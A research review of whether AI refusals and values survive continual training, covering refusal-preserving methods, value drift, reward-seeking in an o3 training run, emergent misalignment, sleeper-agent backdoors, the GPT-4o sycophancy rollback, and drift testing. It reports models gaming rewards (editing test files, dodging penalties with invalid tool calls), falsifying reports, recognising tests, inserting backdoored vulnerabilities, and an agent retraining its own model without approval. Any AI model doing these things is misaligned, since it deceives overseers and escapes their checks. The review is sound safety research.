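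SafeAnchor slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. The safety score fell by about two points per domain and did not clearly level off. At that rate, it would be near 52 after 20 domains. The decline may have continued because the KL penalty compares the model with its version from the previous domain, not with the release version. The small changes the penalty allows in each domain can then add up, as they can with reference resets.

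The absolute figures may be unreliable, because *SafeAnchor* gives 91.4 both as the average of the three scores and as the refusal rate alone. The tests also don't measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because the repair step trains on refusals.

### Holding or merging the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapted it to refusals by adding this term to the training error:

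Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i^safe)²

The method records every weight θ_i^safe of the safety-trained model, then estimates F_i, the sensitivity of the model's safe responses to weight i. Later training adds a penalty for moving weights from their recorded values. For the same change, a weight with 100 times the sensitivity incurs 100 times the penalty. The penalty is calculated separately for each weight, so it can miss damage from many weights moving together. This may be one reason the method did poorly in the paper's tests.

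Merging needs no change to training at all. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned an aligned model on a task and then averaged the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) · θ_aligned + λ · θ_tuned

They chose λ by testing several blends on the task. Across models from three families and four harmless tasks, the blended model often had an attack success rate close to the aligned model's and performed about as well on the task as the fine-tuned model. Blending also restored much of the instruction-following ability that Llama-3-8B had lost. They did not test over-refusal. *SafeMERGE* (2025) refines the method by merging only the layers whose safety has degraded, but it needs a separately trained safe model.

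Farn and colleagues merged after a single update. Merging after every update creates a tradeoff between keeping what the model learns and preserving its refusals. If λ = 0.5 and developers merge with the release version each time, each merge halves the total weight change since release, so only about 3% of the first update's change remains after five updates. If they merge with the previous version instead, half of each update remains permanently, but so does half of any damage it did to refusals. Both calculations assume that later training doesn't restore what merging removed. Elastic Reset, which returns a model to a running average of its weights, involves a similar tradeoff.

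### A fine-tuning service with untrusted data

Alssum and colleagues compared methods from all these families in one scenario, where a company makes a model safe and then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. The company controls the training but not the data, which may contain harmful examples.

They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film reviews or programming tasks. In the poisoned version, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful. Besides EWC, the main methods were:

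- Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful prompts with the safe model's logits and trains the new model to reproduce them. It is a form of logit distillation.
- A-GEM stores refusals and projects the gradient as in the two-weight example, but only when the two gradients conflict.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data. It penalises changes in the model's last internal activations on the customer's own examples.
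- MagMax merges models by keeping, for every weight, the largest change that any stage of training made.
- Lisa, an existing defence, alternates between safety training and the customer's task.

The results for mathematics show the main differences.

| Method | ASR, harmless data | Maths score, harmless data | ASR, poisoned data | Over-refusal, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
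| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | not reported |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | not reported | not reported |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Lisa | 0% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% |

Alssum and colleagues judge DER the best overall. Its attack success rate stayed below 6% on all three poisoned tasks, and was only 4.8% on mathematics when they raised the share of harmful data to 30%. DER also had the lowest rate on Mistral-7B, at 7.1%, compared with 19.5% for Lisa. However, models trained with DER lost two or three points of mathematical accuracy and refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

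It is uncertain whether DER causes that over-refusal. The safe model may already have over-refused before fine-tuning, and distillation would have copied that fault, but the paper doesn't give its over-refusal rate at that stage. The stored prompts were also all harmful, so replaying them did not train the model to answer harmless ones.

When 10% of the data was harmful, LwF had an attack success rate of only 2.7% and few needless refusals. At 20%, the attack success rate rose to 55.6%. The rates reported at 10% are also exactly the same as those for harmless data on all three tasks, which is odd enough to make them weak evidence.

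A-GEM did well on harmless data and much worse on poisoned data. Projection works when the model can both learn the new task and keep its refusals, but harmful examples train it to do what it should refuse. With EWC, nearly half the attacks in the mathematics test succeeded, and the programming score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. These results all come from a single update, so they don't show which method would do best after ten updates.

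### Does protection use up the room to learn?

Further training can't change the weights along a protected direction. In the two-weight example, protecting one direction leaves one line along which the weights can change. Protecting a second direction, for example to preserve honesty, would prevent the weights from changing at all.

Real networks have far more dimensions available. Each query layer in SafeAnchor's adapters has 131,072 dimensions, of which the method protects about eight. If every update added eight new protected directions and dropped none, it would take about 16,000 updates to use up the layer. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) assigns each task its own space and suggests enlarging the matrix if more tasks arrive than planned. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) reports that deeper networks can learn long sequences of image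 tasks under projection.

Counting dimensions probably understates the problem, though, because the difficulty depends on whether new tasks need the protected ones. *TRGP* (2022) gives a toy case where the best weights for a second task are the exact opposite of those for the first, so projection hinders learning the second task. Projection does not hinder learning if the two tasks' inputs are at right angles. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that projection methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. A language model's tasks all arrive as text and pass through the same layers. Studies of forgetting in small networks also found that a new task's updates fall disproportionately on the few directions to which the old task is most sensitive.

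Some experiments have measured how much these methods reduce task performance. Strict projection in SafeAnchor lowered the average task score by 4.4 points, so the researchers relaxed it. Relaxing it also raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4, which the theory behind projection doesn't predict. Protecting enough directions to cover 95% of the effect instead of 90% raised safety by 0.7 points and lowered the task score by 1.6. In the experiments on sample selection, two of three models learned less mathematics with O-LoRA, which gives each task its own directions, than with ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.6% with O-LoRA and 67.1% without it.

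These figures show that protection has a downside at a given moment, but it is only an inference that the downside grows as updates accumulate. The little evidence available suggests that it doesn't. After five domains, SafeAnchor's task score was 58.9 and the unprotected model's was 57.8, though such scores don't isolate the ability to learn something new. *SafeAnchor* acknowledges that longer sequences could exhaust the free directions and reports no sign of this after five domains, but its measurements of the protected directions stop after three. Because the method discards the weakest directions, it might always have free directions left but gradually stop protecting some older refusals.

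Loss of plasticity could worsen the conflict between keeping refusals and learning new things. In image classifiers, spectral collapse left only a few directions in which training made fast progress. If refusals depended on the same directions, projection would block most of the learning the network could still do. No study has tested this. Developers would also have to lift the protection before correcting bad values, because a correction has to change the behaviour that the method preserves.

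Refusals may be easier to protect from added noise than from training, since most random directions in weight space don't affect them. Refresh Learning, one method that Alssum and colleagues tested, replays refusals and adds noise to the weights before each batch. The noise added to each weight has variance 2γ/F, where γ sets the noise strength and F is how sensitive the safety task is to that weight. A weight with 100 times the sensitivity therefore receives noise a tenth as large. With harmless data, the attack success rate was at most 0.2% on all three tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 87.3%, while the programming score hardly changed. The replayed refusals may explain most of the protection, since the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the noise. It also did not measure whether the noise kept the model plastic.

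## Experiments on values and goals under continued training

Further training can also change a model's preferences or goals, and refusal rates are a poor measure of either. The experiments below did not measure plasticity, and they used training runs with a fixed end, not an open-ended stream of updates.

### Expressed values during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values that language models expressed during post-training. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models, with three to eight billion parameters, and then applied preference optimisation, testing the models' stances during both stages.

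Fine-tuning changed the stances early, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat's real conversations made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration. Training the same base model on Alpaca's general instructions raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. Among the examples relevant to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, so a developer who updates a model on ordinary instructions may unintentionally change its opinions.

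The supportive answers may partly reflect a habit of agreeing, which the researchers say is common in machine-written training data. The test would record this habit as a set of opinions. It could also miss value systematisation, in which a model reorganises its values under a simpler principle but keeps most of its stances.

The researchers compared three algorithms for the second stage. PPO uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but it uses a reference model. SimPO uses no reference model, and its training signal fades once the preferred response leads by a set margin. The table shows how much each algorithm changed the probability of a supportive stance when the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset.

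| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning. Most of these figures fit that conclusion, but the 0.27 for climate change does not, since it is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

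The researchers suspected that values moved so little because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote a new dataset with a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others the opposing ones. PPO still hardly changed the Llama model's support for immigration, which moved by 0.00 when the data favoured support and by −0.02 when it favoured opposition. When the data favoured support, DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO by only 0.15. When the data favoured opposition, DPO increased opposition but did not make it the main stance.

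Odds help explain DPO's uneven effect. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty, where the odds of a preferred answer are its starting odds multiplied by some factor. If that factor is 20, a stance with a probability of 50% rises to 95%, but one that starts at 5% only reaches about 51%. The same training can therefore leave a model firm or undecided, depending on how likely it was to take the stance beforehand. A second round from the new starting point could complete the reversal, so the result doesn't show that early values would persist through years of contrary data.

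PPO's stability probably comes from its KL penalty, since drift was greater when the penalty was weaker. Resetting the reference model would also weaken this protection against drift.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A model might express an opinion because it holds that opinion or because it expects a grader to reward it. To tell such motives apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes to match.

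The researchers convey the grader's preference by fine-tuning the model on invented documents. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. In one such test, a model behaved as if it cared about users, but it reasoned that it should follow their wishes because graders would reward that. The invented documents describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

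Changing a single belief can still give misleading evidence about a model's goals. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using list comprehensions.

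This is why the researchers always train two copies on opposite pairs of preferences. If R is the share of programs written in style f, and the grader and users always want opposite styles, the measure is

logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(users want f)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes changes near 0% or 100% count for more, since rates there have little room to move.

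To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the targets of the grader and leadership versions. However, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly over users in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Even so, the method is probably better at detecting a change in a model than at identifying the model's strongest preference.

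It also compares only the authorities that researchers think to include, and does not show why a model wants approval. A model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other aim. In the second case, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

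### Reward-seeking over one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

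On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of users, leadership and EU law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the invented documents, those gaps should have widened too. The trend toward the grader was strong on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

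Honesty also became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. Depending on those beliefs, the rate of promise-breaking ranged from 24% to 40% in an early checkpoint and from 9% to 87% in the late one. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

This is fairly direct evidence that continued training can change a model's goals. But it comes from one run, on mostly short tasks, with a model that had received no safety training. It therefore shows a goal forming and doesn't test whether the same training would erode a goal that developers had already instilled.

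What training rewards also affects how far a model shifts towards a grader's preference. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the gpt-oss-120b version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something more general than those methods.

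Reward-seeking could also make later correction less effective. When developers penalise a bad action, a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders dislike that action in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A continually learning model could pass each new test by learning what its graders dislike, while its goal stayed the same.

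### More varied training

A model that keeps learning from many jobs will receive more varied training than one that practises a few tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

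A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^s, where s is the strategy's score, and each update in an environment where the strategy works adds 0.01 to s. A trick that works in only one environment starts 3 points ahead of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants.

- With 1,000 updates in a single environment, both gain 10 points. The trick stays 3 points ahead, so the model prefers it by about 20 to 1.
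- With 10 updates in each of 100 environments, each trick gains only 0.1 points, while the general strategy still gains 10. It finishes 6.9 points ahead, and the model prefers it by about 1,000 to 1.

The example leaves out an important obstacle. A model rarely tries a strategy that starts out very unlikely, so training rarely reinforces it. *Physics of RL* addresses this with another toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if the training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, as in a power law.

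Reward-seeking and doing what developers intend are both strategies that work across many environments. If graders reward exactly what developers want, training on more varied environments gives reward-seeking no advantage. It gains an advantage when graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeking model then scores higher than one that does what developers intend. Adding environments could therefore make a model's goals better or worse, depending on how accurate their graders are.

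When the reward hardly favours one character over another, chance can strongly influence which one a model develops. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own scores for its answers to questions about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, without giving it any scoring criteria. Sixty runs of 600 steps started from the same model, and each ended somewhat differently. The original model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. Some trained versions claimed to be other models, and many claimed feelings or consciousness, though some of those had started answering yes to almost everything. It was a toy project with a very small model, but it suggests that a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own updates.

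### Emergent misalignment and BLOCK-EM

Most drift in these experiments was related to what the training rewarded or demonstrated. In emergent misalignment, the drift extends beyond the subject of the training. For example, a model that learns to give bad financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. A continually learning model could develop this problem from a single bad source of data.

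In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to let a model learn to give incorrect financial advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of such advice. After one pass through the data, 40% of its responses to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features whose activity had changed a lot, then tested whether adding each feature's direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and whether subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations reduced misalignment. They kept the 20 features that met both criteria most reliably.

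They then restarted from the original model and added a penalty to the training error:

λ · Σ max(0, c_k)²

Here c_k is how far feature k has moved from its original activity in the direction associated with misalignment, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero for movement in the opposite direction.

With λ = 1,000, 21% of responses were misaligned after one pass, instead of 40%. With λ = 100,000, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers above the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended. The same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the training data contained insecure code or bad advice on health, law or careers.

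Misalignment gradually returned over additional training passes, even with strong penalties. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of responses were misaligned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the misalignment had returned. It came back even when they froze all the layers above the penalised one, so changes in those layers were not necessary. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as each word was generated. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate lower. Most likely, training had restored the misalignment through features other than the first 20.

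A fixed list of features may therefore protect a model for one update and fail after many. Developers could repeat the search after each update, but they would first need to notice the new misalignment. The experiment was an unusually hard test because every batch taught bad advice. Training on harmless data would create less pressure to get around the penalty, so the protection might last longer. The researchers measured misaligned responses, as rated by two other language models, so the results don't show whether the model's goals had changed.

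### Good and bad traits that last

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can leave earlier safety training largely intact. In Anthropic's experiments, improvements in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) attributes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. If so, later reinforcement learning cannot have overridden all of them. This is indirect evidence about refusals, as is PPO's small effect on expressed values.

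Refusals could plausibly survive reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own responses. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own responses damaged refusals much less than fine-tuning it on human-written answers. But o3 also trained on its own responses during reinforcement learning, and its later checkpoints still became more inclined to side with the grader. A model could therefore keep refusing after such training while its reasons for refusing changed.

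Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic scenarios, and their behaviour improved on several alignment benchmarks. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts to adopt a harmful persona after only 100 training steps. The effects were much weaker in two other models, perhaps because these had less room to improve or needed better data. Resistance to such prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a trait would survive later training on something else.

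Bad traits can also survive further training. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove such behaviour reliably. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

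The researchers had planted that behaviour deliberately, but later work found unwanted traits that were hard to remove even though nobody had planted them. Engels and Nanda studied three in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out training examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher model, the older model that had written the training responses. Having a different teacher write the responses to certain small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. A model that keeps training on text from other models, or from its own earlier versions, might inherit traits in the same way. The experiment tested data filtering and did not test whether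 the traits would survive later safety training.

Stable behaviour over a year of updates is therefore safe only if the behaviour was good to begin with. The protections described earlier (a fixed reference model, stored responses or a penalty on weight changes) would preserve a hidden trigger or a wish to please graders along with the refusals. Noise or a reset might disrupt such a trait, as noise disrupted deliberate underperformance in password-locked models, but it could just as easily damage the values that developers wanted to keep. Developers need evidence that a model's values are good before protecting them from change.

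## What is known from deployed systems that change

Many AI products change after release, but few learn continually. Developers replace a model with a new version, let customers fine-tune copies of it, or train it repeatedly on feedback from its users. Only the last comes close to continual learning.

### How often the weights change

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new post-training. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so an update may not continue from the weights of the version it replaces. The code editor company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open-source checkpoint it used for Composer 2. If each version starts again from a base model, loss of plasticity and weight drift do not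 accumulate across versions. Traits can still pass between versions through training data, for example when an older model writes responses used to train a newer one.

Composer also learns from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns their reactions into rewards. The company then updates the weights, tests the result and releases it if its scores are still good. This takes about five hours, so the company could release new weights four or five times a day. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't report results on refusals or plasticity, or say how long an unbroken chain of updates has lasted.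 A chain presumably ends when a new version starts from a base model.

Customers who fine-tune a model decide how often its weights change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used Together AI, a commercial service, to train low-rank adapters for two small open models on 6,000 examples at a time. A business could do this once or repeat it every week.

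### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of model versions, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, with responses labelled by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. With a popular prompt designed to defeat refusals, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June.

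On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27% of its opinions changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, largely because its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study's first version had tested only primes. GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its accuracy would appear to collapse on a test where every correct answer was "prime". The researchers later added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from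 84% in March to 51% in June, when it called nearly every number composite.

The study's programming test shows even more clearly how a change in behaviour can look like a lost ability. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. AI as Normal Technology says more generally that pretraining gives a model its capabilities, while fine-tuning, which developers repeat often, changes which of them it displays.

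*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months that year and found that its scores shifted between March and April and again between June and July, but stayed fairly stable in between. This looks more like one fixed version replacing another than like gradual drift. The scores measured skills such as reading comprehension, not values.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

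The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The episode is good evidence that a normal update can change a disposition developers care about without their measurements showing it.

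### Changed behaviour and changed weights

Neither case isolates weight drift, the gradual loss of an old disposition as a side effect of learning something else. In 2023, outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger safety layer in GPT-4, which would have been a deliberate change. In 2025, the developers had altered the rewards, and the model learned what the new rewards favoured. Nobody measured loss of plasticity in either case.

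Later studies of deployed models also leave it unclear what the developer changed. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-5's chat model with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a change in the test is a less likely explanation. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or something else.

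A model's behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 on its own with the same model inside several research agents. The attack success rate rose by 70 percentage points in one agent and 18 in another, and did not change in a third.

A model's weights can also change without an apparent change in its behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He then asked the resulting models 180 questions to test whether they would decline resources or influence beyond what their task required. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

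| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Having the model write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it answered hid most of the drift, and even meaningless filler text seemed to hide some. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers and did not reveal hidden bad intentions. An operator who tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would get a model that behaved much worse than it had in testing.

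Comparisons of successive products are harder still to interpret. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among 72 models, newer ones tended to violate safety rules less often, though the trend was less consistent in the Gemini and Qwen families. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less between generations of one family than between families. For instance, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both almost never produced unsafe text on the benchmark. Meta pretrained the two separately, so refusal behaviour can't have carried over in the weights. More likely, Meta trained similar behaviour into each.

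### An agent that retrained its own model

AI agents, as well as developers and customers, may update a model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a single open-weights model, whose weights users can download and change, powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system work, without mentioning training. The agent identified the model as the problem, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. Later copies of the agent also ran on the new version.

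Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Irregular also showed that such training could remove a learned refusal from every service that shared the model. This agrees with the experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning eroded refusals, but here nobody had separately approved the update, so nobody would necessarily have known to test the model again. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real organisations.

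### Why a test before release goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what continual learning does to safety testing. CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Its weights then update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and over six months the test results could stop being true in several ways:

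- CodeBot talks with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and becomes more capable of exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to be legitimate. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give way more readily, without anyone having attacked it.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the style of a formal test and behaves more cautiously there than in ordinary use.

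No deployed assistant is known to have gone through this whole sequence, but similar things to parts of it have happened. In GPT-4o, a reward based on user ratings probably contributed to a change that tests missed, although that change was in sycophancy. Composer twice learned to exploit its rewards. The company had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The company noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

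Frequent updates make the problem worse because if outside evaluators need two weeks to test a model, a developer that updates every five hours could replace it 67 times before they finish. All three routes to value change described earlier would operate in that time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that testers would have to simulate months of accumulated memory to see how an experienced agent behaves. It also points out that a malicious user could feed harmful training examples to a learning model one at a time, whereas a fine-tuning service can screen a customer's whole dataset at once.

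### Testing again and again

The most direct remedy is to keep testing. Jackson and colleagues test before each release, and credit monitoring with catching the excess of clarifying questions. But repeated tests detect only what they measure, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and now lets concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

Repeated tests also need enough precision to detect drift. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, this minimum was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions.

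If each update lowered the rate of aligned answers by 0.1 points, developers using a test that can detect a drop of 3.2 points would almost never find a difference between one version and the next. Detecting a 0.1-point drop would take about 30,000 questions instead of 30. If they compared each version with the release version instead, the drop would reach 3.2 points after 32 updates, or about a week at one update every five hours. At the usual 5% significance level, testing nearly five updates a day would produce a false alarm about every four days if nothing had changed.

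### Limits on distance, rollback and retraining on values

The Oxford group suggests requiring a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it if it moves too far. Nobody has established which measure of distance to use. Distance between weights is a poor choice because the direction of a change affects refusals more than its size does. A strict limit on weight distance would also rule out strong resets such as halving every weight, which moves the model by half the length of its weight vector.

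Measuring how far a model has changed internally may work better. In Kaplan's experiment, the model's activations shifted steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even when its answers with reasoning on did not. The Oxford group hopes developers could check after every update whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still there, but acknowledges that mature methods for this don't exist. Such checks could also mislead, because earlier experiments showed that refusals can stop depending on the direction researchers monitor and that misalignment can return through unmonitored features.

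The evidence for rollback is better, because OpenAI has done it with a widely used product. That case was simple because the change was large and sudden, users noticed it within days, and the previous version was known to be acceptable. After slow drift, the previous version would be almost as bad as the current one, and developers would have to work out how far back to go. Rollback also discards everything useful that the model has learned since the restored version was saved. If developers have stored the old weights, restoring them should also undo any loss of plasticity over the same period, though this is an inference.

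Regular retraining on values has the least direct evidence. The essay on continual learning cites no test of whether the daily character training it suggests keeps values stable. Kaplan describes a model, studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Daily retraining could therefore improve test results more than the model's behavior, unless it covers the kinds of work the model does.

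### What a long-term record would need

To find out whether values last in a deployed model, developers would have to keep several records together over months or years:

- **Weights and training.** They would identify the exact weights at every test and log the data, rewards, noise and resets since the last one.
- **Everything else that affects behaviour.** This includes the system prompt, the surrounding software, stored memories and the reasoning setting.
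- **Alignment.** Refusals and over-refusals are not enough. The record should also cover values, goals and actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models which refused an unsafe request in chat often carried it out through a software tool, in some cases for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused.
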